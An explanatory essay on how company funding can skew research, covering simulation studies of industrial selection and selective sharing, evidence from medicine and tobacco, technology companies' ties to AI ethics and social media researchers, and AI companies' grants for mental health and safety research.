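The agency also has to choose carefully whom to fund. Holman and Bruner added an independent funder to their simulation that supported every scientist above a certain level of output. This made the bias worse, because the company's money had helped its favoured scientists reach that level. In the chatbot example, an agency that doubled the output of anyone publishing two papers a year would fund only the researchers studying users, and the odds would then quadruple each round. The simulated community did better when the independent funder didn't count company-funded trials towards a scientist's output.

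The same arithmetic applies to donors who worry about AI. If a charity supports only researchers who already believe that advanced AI is dangerous, those researchers' share of papers and posts will tend to grow, whether or not they are right.

### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also mislead officials with research it had no part in. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates scientists comparing a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. Simulated officials start out giving the new treatment, on average, a 25% chance of being better. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the real results that happen to favour the old treatment. In many versions of the simulation, the scientists reach the right answer while the officials become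 nearly certain of the wrong one.

The main reason is that small studies often give misleading results by chance. Suppose the officials are trying to decide whether the new treatment works 55% or 45% of the time. The true rate is 55%, and 20 scientists each test the treatment on ten patients. About 26% of such studies will record fewer than five successes, so the propagandist will have about five to share. An official who saw all 20 studies, with 110 successes among 200 patients, would go from 25% to about 95% confident that the new treatment is better. One who saw only five studies with four successes each would drop to about 4%.

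Larger studies produce fewer misleading results to pick from. With 100 patients, about 13% of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in 1,000 would. The simulated officials were also harder to mislead when the new treatment was much better than the old one or when they consulted more scientists. Adding scientists to the field often didn't help if officials still consulted the same number, because a bigger field also produces more misleading results to share.

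Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a propagandist who ran studies and published only the convenient ones. This worked best when the propagandist split the work into many tiny studies. But sharing other people's results was often more effective, as well as cheaper and less risky. Sharing also works well alongside industrial selection, because funding scientists who tend to get convenient results gives the propagandist more to share.

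The simulated officials are more trusting than many real ones, because they never discount what the propagandist tells them. But real officials can discount a briefing only if they know who paid for it. The same is true of grantees' comments on regulations.

### Distraction research

Distraction research is sound work that draws attention to causes of a harm other than the donor's product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Coca-Cola funded research on obesity and lack of exercise, and fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints. The tobacco industry's research council supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were true and important for public health, but they also gave cigarette makers another cause of lung cancer to blame.

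Research can distract from how a company designed its product by focusing on how people use it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies have encouraged this in misinformation research, for example by funding or helping with studies of labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. Such labels may well be useful, but if most studies test ways to change users' behaviour, regulators will know little about the effects of changing a company's recommendation system.

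*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses causal models to show that accurate research can mislead even a careful reader. In a simplified version of the argument, an official initially gives sugary drinks and lack of exercise each a 50% chance of being a major cause of obesity, independently of each other. The official then learns that obesity is rising and that at least one of the two must be responsible, which raises the chance for each to two thirds. If good research then shows that lack of exercise is a major cause, the chance for sugary drinks falls back to 50%. The official has reasoned correctly at every step, but if sugary drinks are also a major cause, the new research has moved the official further from the truth.

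In this example, the official needs equally good research on sugary drinks, and cutting research on exercise would not help. The historians Johns and Oppenheimer, whose work O'Connor and Freeborn discuss, defend industry funding more generally. They argue that when the sugar industry paid for research on dietary fat and heart disease, it supported mainstream scientists who did good work, with little sign that the money affected their findings. Egg and dairy groups were funding research on sugar and heart disease at the same time, so each side paid for evidence that was unwelcome to the other.

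Competition might protect AI research in a similar way. A company would welcome a study showing that a rival's chatbot is worse for teenagers than its own. But no AI company has much reason to fund research on the harms of features that all chatbots share.

Companies can also go further than industrial selection by influencing which questions researchers think are worth asking. According to History News Network, the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein worked on nudging consumers to reduce their carbon footprints, an idea that BP had promoted with an online calculator. They later concluded that the industry's framing had directed researchers towards consumers and away from the main source of the problem.

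### Evidence from medicine, tobacco and food

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The table gives its main estimates as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones did.

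| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

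Sponsored studies did no worse than others on standard measures of quality and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment), so careless work is unlikely to explain the favourable results. The choice of what to test is a more plausible reason. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be well run and still not show whether a competitor's drug works better.

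Companies may also get more favourable results because they pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising. Neither explanation accounts for why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often, as the table's last row shows. That suggests some authors described their findings too generously, so honest selection probably doesn't fully explain the favourable reports.

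In other fields the effect varies. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded nutrition studies had only 3.2% more positive findings than others. For tobacco, Hendlin and colleagues (2019) reviewed articles on harm reduction, the idea that smokers should switch to less dangerous products. Industry-funded articles strongly favoured it, while the rest were evenly divided. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would funding that changed researchers' minds.

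These studies all compare findings, while others examine whether companies affect which topics researchers study. A review led by Alice Fabbri found 36 articles on this question in a range of fields. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour research on products and activities that companies could sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018). Fabbri also looked at projects sponsored by food companies, of which 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% highly processed foods. The gap is suggestive, but it would be more informative alongside the same figures for independently funded projects.

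*Whose shoulders is health research standing on* notes that some studies found that industry money shifts university research towards companies' needs, while others found no significant shift. Many of these studies relied on surveys or interviews, which can miss industrial selection. For example, a researcher who has always studied exercise can truthfully say that Coca-Cola's money made no difference to their choice of topic.

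### The price of changing a scientist's topic

Donors could also pay scientists to switch topics, but that would cost far more. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for research on specific subjects, such as brain tumours in children. Scientists mostly applied when the subject was already close to their own work, and the amount on offer mattered much less. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

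Myers estimated that moving a scientist's next project one standard deviation further from their past work takes a fourfold increase in expected grant money. An earlier version of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. This change in topic is small. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine for a monkey virus related to HIV. Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that a 30% change would take about $4 million, far more than the NIH's common grants provide.

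A company that wants more research on a topic will therefore usually find it cheaper to fund people who already work on it. OpenAI's $100,000 grants for economic policy research, for example, probably attracted mostly economists already interested in AI. Myers's dollar figures may not apply to economists, who mainly need data and time, whereas a single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000. Graduate students are probably cheaper to attract in any field, because they have not yet specialised.

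Myers also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who lost because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners' publications moved towards the competition's subject, but the effect faded after four to five years. If company grants work the same way, many grantees will return to their old interests when the money stops. But Myers followed only the applicants, not the students they trained. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, such students account for much of the lasting change.

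### Choosing for quality or relevance

Companies can reply that they simply fund good researchers who work on relevant subjects. The Cochrane results partly support this, since sponsored studies were as well conducted as others on most measures. An AI company also has good reason to fund research that its own staff can use, such as user research that shows how teenagers use its chatbot.

The relevance argument is a better defence of the company's motives than of its effect on the field. In the chatbot example, the share of papers on users rises to 89% whether the donor wants to avoid scrutiny or finds that research more useful. The argument is also weaker for distraction research, such as the exercise studies Coca-Cola funded, because exercise is not part of the company's business.

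Comparing a company's rejected applications with the ones it funded would help to separate the explanations. Independent reviewers could read all the applications without knowing which were funded. They would score each for quality, relevance to the company's work, and how likely its methods were to produce findings the company would welcome. A researcher could then test whether applications more likely to produce welcome findings were funded more often than others of equal quality and relevance. If they were, that would be good evidence that the company was selecting for convenient results.

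Renewals would provide another test, because they show how a company treats the same researcher after good and bad news. In the heart drug case, Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began studying the drugs more rigorously, and the companies then cancelled his contracts. His work had become better and more relevant to patients' safety, so a concern for quality or relevance doesn't easily explain the decision. The companies might have objected to the cost of longer studies, and one case proves little. But if an AI company regularly renewed grants after welcome findings and dropped equally good researchers after unwelcome ones, it would be hard to argue that it was choosing on merit.

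## What studies show about technology company funding of research

Companies rarely publish the records needed to follow a grant from application to findings, so researchers have mostly counted ties between scientists and technology companies. They have found ties in as few as 9% of papers and among as many as 97% of professors. Much of that range arises because researchers defined a tie differently, and none of the figures shows by itself that money changed what anyone studied or concluded.

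### Professors with company funding

The most quoted figure is that 58% of AI ethics professors have taken money from large technology companies. It comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares these companies with the tobacco industry.

In 1954, after magazine articles linked smoking to lung cancer and cigarette sales fell, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health experts. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

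The public learned of the motives behind this funding only through documents released in litigation. No comparable documents exist for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intend to influence academia. They argue that the funding can still have similar effects by improving the companies' image, giving them a voice at universities and conferences, affecting what scientists study and identifying academics who will support them.

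The study measured how common this funding was among all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Direct funding meant any grant or award, at any point in a career, from one of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Uber. A wider measure also counted company funding for graduate or postdoctoral work and any past job at one of the companies, including internships. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020. The information came from the professors' own websites and CVs, which were often incomplete.

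| Professors | Directly funded, among those with known funding | Directly funded, as a share of the whole group | Any financial tie, among those with known ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% of 267 | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% of 135 | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% of 49 | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 58% therefore represents 19 people. Another 16 ethics professors disclosed too little about their funding to be classified. If none of them had taken company money, the share for the whole group would be 39%, and if all of them had, 71%. AI professors in general were just as likely to have direct funding as those who wrote about ethics, so these data offer little evidence that companies singled out ethicists.

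The 97% figure is probably too high. A professor with a sparse CV counts as tied if it lists a single internship, but counts as unknown and is left out of the percentage if it lists none. Both measures also treat someone who won a small Google award 15 years ago the same as someone whose whole laboratory depends on Google. The paper's claim that 58% of ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money" goes further than a record of past awards can support.

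Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 commentary articles (59%) on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with past financial ties to the companies. A later study of AI funding misdescribed the 59% as a finding about papers in top AI journals.

Williams reported in *The paper has been very divisive* (2021) that one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Abdalla and Abdalla chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that an algorithm has damaged democracy. The analogy is useful for suggesting what to look for in technology company funding, but it isn't evidence that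 the same patterns exist there.

Some academics argued that peer review would catch biased work. But medicine had peer review too, and reviewers can't assess papers that nobody had the money to write. Others said researchers know who pays them and can still criticise the company. Mohamed Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that research in other fields finds that funding has an effect even when it is no secret.

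Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who had decided to refuse Google's money, said at a conference in 2020 that "maybe a single person can do a good job" of keeping funding and research separate, VentureBeat reported. But if many people take money from the same source, Abebe said, the community will shift towards work that serves that source. Like industrial selection, this can happen even if every researcher is honest.

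Mohamed Abdalla is an example of how little a tie to industry can reveal about someone's views. He had interned at Google and received support from the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry. His paper's wider measure would count the internship as a tie to Big Tech.

### What AI papers declare

Counting papers instead of people gives a much lower figure. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences on AI and related fields such as computer vision and language processing. They used a database that extracts funders' names mainly from papers' acknowledgements. They classified the common funders by hand and matched the rarer ones with software, counting a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit.

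Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, about 51% of papers had public or non-profit funding and 39% declared no funding. The recent fall in company funding might only mean that companies began publishing elsewhere. For example, Meta released its LLaMA language model with a preprint, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. The data also end just as ChatGPT appeared, so they miss most of the boom in AI spending.

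Industry-funded papers received a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. This doesn't show that the money made the papers influential, because companies may pick researchers who are already well known. Companies also publish widely used tools. Thousands of researchers cite the paper on Meta's PyTorch software because they use the software.

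Two of the paper's other citation statistics are misleading. It reports that 12% of industry-funded papers and 4% of publicly or non-profit-funded papers are highly cited, but these figures appear to be each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so industry-funded papers needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while papers in the other group needed 893. Gnewuch and Ruas also say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, based on a correlation of 0.133. The share explained is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

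The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity". Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but the other two groups favoured their own kind of paper even more strongly, so this is weak evidence that industry-funded research is unusually insular. The "recency bias" is small, at about three months. Industry-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years for papers without declared funding.

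Funding statements undercount company support. Authors sometimes forget or omit a funder, and they may not think of free computing credits, model access or a company's data as funding. A statement about one paper also doesn't cover the author's earlier grants or jobs, and company employees may see no reason to list their salary as funding.

Author affiliations reveal some industry ties that acknowledgements miss. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 27.65% of papers on language processing had at least one author who worked in industry, rising to more than a third in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas found that about 11% of the language papers they studied, published from 2018 to 2022, declared industry funding. The periods and samples differ, but those differences probably don't explain such a wide gap.

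Another problem is that a grant from the OpenAI Foundation could count as non-profit funding under this method, even though the foundation's wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock. So could a grant from an AI company founder's private charity, or from a donor who wants AI development to slow down.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked authors' histories rather than relying on their declarations. The results matter for AI because three of the four companies they examined, Meta, Google and Microsoft, are also major AI developers. In both fields, outside researchers need the companies' data to study how people use the products.

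The sample was 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, with 1,210 authors. The researchers searched publication records and companies' lists of award winners for authors who had received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them or collaborated with its employees. They confirmed the funding and employment ties by hand. An article had a disclosable tie if at least one author had such a tie within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

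By this definition, 49% of the papers had a disclosable tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Authors failed to disclose funding and jobs about as often as collaboration, so confusion over one type of tie doesn't seem to be the cause.

The 49% does not mean that companies paid for half the research. Past collaboration was the most common tie, and it need not involve any money. One author is also enough to count the whole paper, although only 21% of authors had a tie. If ties were spread at random, a paper with three authors would have about a 51% chance of including at least one, since

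$$1-0.79^3\approx0.51$$

Company ties were unevenly spread across authors. The top 10% accounted for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration, and nearly every author with six or more papers in the sample had a tie.

But the method misses much of the funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors, they found that public records captured only 14% of the years in which a given company had funded them. Many of the missing years probably belong to people with other known ties, so the true share of tied papers is likely higher than 49%, but not in proportion to the number of missing years.

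Editors and reviewers had ties as well. Editors with recent company links handled 35% of the papers for which the researchers could identify an academic editor, and none of the published papers mentioned those links. About 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named also had ties. Assuming that anonymous reviewers are similar, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers. This is much shakier than the 49%, since it rests on 82 named reviewers, and a reviewer with an old Google grant may have been perfectly fair. (Reviewers might have told the journals about their ties privately.)

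The researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the works they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how users respond to false headlines. They were unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, meaning the effects of the platform as a whole. Research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks had about the expected share.

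One would expect this pattern if companies were drawing attention towards users and away from their own products. Grants may have led some scientists to change topic, or industrial selection may have favoured those who already studied false headlines. But the same people might have published the same papers without the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether funding changed scientists' priorities or companies selected scientists who already had them. They also can't tell whether ties to companies help scientists become prominent or companies seek out scientists who are already prominent. Comparing scientists' work before and after their first grant would help show whether the money changed their topics. To find out whether it gave them an advantage, researchers would also need to compare them with similar scientists who received none.

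Papers with industry ties also got about twice as much attention, including in news coverage and policy documents. Exclusive data, company publicity or the authors' fame could explain this.

Some of the researchers disclosed minor ties of their own to technology companies. Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and Microsoft has given money and cloud credits to the University of Washington centre where those two work. The paper shows no sign that such ties made them reluctant to criticise the companies.

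### What AI companies study themselves

Companies' own papers show which questions they choose to research when they alone decide. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, May 2025) compares research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six leading US universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with help from an OpenAI model, classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

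About 16% of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies' work concentrated on aligning models with human intentions and testing them, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias.

The researchers then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to eight areas of risk. They counted papers with authors from several institutions fractionally, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. The last two columns of the table adjust for that difference.

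| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring and advertising | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
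| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Universities devoted nearly three times as much of their research output to misinformation as companies did, two and a half times as much to medical settings, and about 1.7 times as much to finance. Companies devoted twice as much of theirs to accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors. That makes commercial sense, because customers notice when a chatbot makes things up. In each of the other four areas, companies had seven papers or fewer, which is too few for a meaningful comparison.

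Research on the risks of AI in use made up only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but universities neglected them nearly as much. One likely reason for the universities' neglect is that only the companies can see how millions of people use their products.

The counts are also a rough guide to safety research. The keyword search picked up any paper that mentioned hospitals or clinicians, and only 26% of the medical papers were about safety. Universities often have medical schools, which could explain much of that gap. The search might not have counted a paper on chatbots and delusions under behaviour, because it looked for terms such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion".

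The companies' research priorities do not have to be commercial, either. Strauss and colleagues partly attribute these priorities to a belief at AI companies that the gravest danger comes from future, more autonomous models. Staff who sincerely believe this would study alignment even if it did not increase profits. The study's funders include the Omidyar Network and two other foundations, and its main recommendation, giving outsiders access to usage data, fits the mission of the AI Disclosures Project, where several of the researchers work. These connections do not affect the study's counts, but they may help explain why the researchers describe such a modest gap so strongly.

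### OpenAI's mental health grants

OpenAI's $2 million programme on AI and mental health pays outsiders to study one of these neglected risks. The company opened applications on 1 December 2025 and closed them 18 days later. It had received more than 1,000 by late January, according to an update to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). Even if every grant were for $50,000, the programme could fund only 40.

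In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2025) offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000 and had a panel of internal researchers and experts choose the winners. The suggested topics included how people express distress in different cultures, whether safeguards work when people use slang, and how chatbots should talk to teenagers or the bereaved. OpenAI wanted research papers as well as results it could use, such as datasets and scoring guides. The call included no terms on who would control publication, though individual grant agreements may have.

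Most of these topics concern how a chatbot should respond to someone who is already in distress. None directly covers whether long conversations with a chatbot make people ill, or whether features such as flattery or memory make things worse. Testing the safeguards could still embarrass the company. Applicants could also propose other topics, but having three weeks to write a proposal gives them good reason to stay close to the list.

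*Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) gives the fullest version of the "grantwashing" criticism. It uses the word for small, well-publicised grants to research that can't succeed because the company withholds the information and resources the research needs. It argues that good research on mental health harms needs large samples, access to patients and support for people at risk, and that underfunded studies will "inevitably produce inconclusive results". The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum grant.

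$50,000 could pay for a good test of whether ChatGPT recognises slang for self-harm in Tagalog, but not for following thousands of users for years, which is how one might learn whether chatbots cause psychosis. On questions like the second, many small studies could do some harm by giving a company more misleading results to cite, as in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations.

Their complaint about access to data is stronger. OpenAI says it has ways to detect signs of distress in conversations, and its records could show which kinds of use tend to precede distress. Matias and Epps argue that the company could share such data while protecting users' privacy. Without it, even a well-funded outside team would have to rely on volunteers and users' memories.

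In 2019, Meta gave six scientists $50,000 each to study safety and well-being on Instagram. A court in Washington, D.C., later found that Meta's leaders had pressed internal researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability. The case is a good reason to be wary of companies that advertise their support for research, but it is not evidence about OpenAI.

Finally, accepting company funding can create problems for scientists. In Matias and Epps's projects, grieving families who blamed technology companies refused to talk to scientists funded by those companies. A lawyer could use even a $5,000 grant to attack a scientist who testifies as an expert witness.

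There is a case for accepting OpenAI's grants for mental health research. People were using chatbots in mental health crises long before public agencies could fund large studies of the problem. A researcher who finds that safeguards miss a common phrase for suicide can help OpenAI fix them within weeks, and the company has asked for that kind of result. Refusing the grant would leave the work to OpenAI's own staff or to nobody. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts, reports doubts about the rigour and neutrality of company research, but also stresses the value of companies' usage data and research talent.

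Scientists who refuse company funding on their own also gain little. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed", since they lose funding while their competitors keep theirs.

Whether to accept company money probably depends on the project. A researcher testing safeguards risks little as long as they can publish freely, but one who hopes to interview bereaved families or testify about whether ChatGPT caused a death would do better to find funding elsewhere. Matias and Epps, who don't object to company money as such, want AI companies to commit 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, following the example of the Human Genome Project, which set aside a similar share for research on ethical, legal and social questions.

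### If companies withdrew their money

Most AI research at universities would probably continue without company grants. Companies funded about one in ten of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded about half. But these figures are shares of papers, not dollars, and they leave out most computing credits and data. Some institutions would also lose far more than others, such as the Vector Institute, which would have to replace about a third of its budget.

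Public money might not replace lost company grants. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, two federal agencies that support many academic AI researchers, faced major cuts. One researcher expected this to drive more people with doctorates into industry. If scientists who lost company grants also moved to industry, companies would have more control over research, because they would be choosing projects for employees rather than grantees.

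In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities cannot compete with companies in building the most advanced AI and should concentrate on judging and checking research. That work costs less, so universities would depend less on company grants, though they would still need access to the companies' models and data.

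OpenAI's $2 million for mental health research would pay for about three median grants from the National Institute of Mental Health, so a public agency could easily replace it. The agency would probably fund fewer, larger studies and might take much longer to choose them, and it couldn't supply OpenAI's usage data.

Ending company funding would not quickly undo any effect it has had on a field, because scientists trained to study false headlines would keep their posts. But a sudden withdrawal could help show what that effect was. If Meta cut its academic grants after a fall in its share price, for example, the timing would have little to do with the research. Researchers could then check whether former grantees moved towards studying platform design over the next few years more than similar scientists who had never taken Meta's money.

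## AI company grants to safety researchers

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent disasters, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus. A researcher in this field may live on a fellowship from an AI company, use free credits from the company to test its models, and hope to work there. The researcher's findings could delay the company's next product or give legislators a reason to regulate the company.

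Drug companies, like AI companies, fund and hire many of the scientists who test their products. But a hospital can buy an approved drug and run its own trial, whereas outsiders can't study an unreleased AI model, or look inside a closed one, unless the company lets them. AI companies' influence on research is also hard to measure when the same few companies provide money, access and jobs, because a comparison group would need researchers who receive none of the three.

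### The main programmes

The OpenAI Foundation probably runs the largest programme with ties to an AI company. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants in mid-2026 through its AI resilience programme, which by then also covered cybersecurity. He named no recipients and did not explain how the foundation chooses them.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, estimates that the foundation will give $250 million in this area in 2026. It lists the foundation as having no open application process and two staff, compared with 70 at Coefficient Giving. Many of the digest's figures are guesses, but if the staffing figure is roughly right, a very small team under an OpenAI co-founder decides where the money goes.

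Companies also pay researchers directly. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentoring from OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset in return. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a similar programme, whose fellows usually publish their work, and that Google places students on its research teams for several months.

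Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contribute to the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 and has raised more than $10 million. Other donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund's second cohort of 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 applicants, received more than $5 million, or about $450,000 each. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until the institute began to close in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' own industry body, then took over. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects.

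Companies have less control over the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute says the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60 projects. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million.

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or 21% of the fund's total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted and did not influence the selection. The dates support this. Applications closed in September 2025, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that backs the fund. OpenAI's contribution became public on 20 February 2026, the day the first grants were awarded, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join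 UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's money would cover about 12 projects. In later rounds, officials hoping for another donation will know who the donors are when they write the call for proposals.

An earlier OpenAI programme shows how quickly a company's priorities can change. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in connection with its Superalignment team. Five months later both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

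### Topics and model access

The topics in these programmes suit AI companies fairly well. The AI Safety Fund asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. The priorities of OpenAI's fellowship include evaluation, robustness and the oversight of agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* includes how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Good research on these topics would make the companies' products safer and easier to sell. None of the topics directly covers whether a company should delay a model or what it should owe to people its models harm.

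That is weak evidence of steering, because funders with no need to please AI companies choose similar topics. Coefficient Giving has paid for tests of whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, and governments want those answers too. Technical programmes can also reasonably leave liability law to lawyers. The best evidence would come from following applicants over time. A researcher could check whether the 60 winners of Alignment Project grants later moved closer to the topics in the call for proposals than the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not receive grants. This comparison would measure the effect of the whole fund and could not isolate the effect of OpenAI's share.

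In-kind support can unintentionally favour some research methods over others. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits through the Alignment Project. Researchers can use credits to run thousands of experiments on a chatbot, but not to pay human participants. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI*, one researcher said a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Another had abandoned a $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. Company credits widen this cost gap, which would exist without them.

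A company can also withdraw in-kind support. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for its models but no access to its internal systems. If OpenAI stopped the credits, a fellow with money could buy more, but a team that relies on an unreleased model could not buy access if the company withdrew it. In its announcement of the Alignment Project grant, OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power.

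The clearest precedent comes from social media, where Facebook in 2021 disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Facebook said their browser tool collected users' data without permission, while the researchers said the company wanted to stop work that exposed its problems. The case shows that a company can halt a project abruptly, but the concern that AI companies use access to punish safety researchers is so far supported only by argument. Researchers can partly protect themselves by downloading open models, which no company can take back, but their findings may not hold for the newest closed models.

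### Jobs and criticism

Safety researchers often train with the people who may later hire them. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), a research fellowship, pays $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, and its mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a MATS figure that 80% of its former fellows find jobs in the field, including at AI companies and in the US government. In early 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for a San Francisco conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that this was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI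 and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

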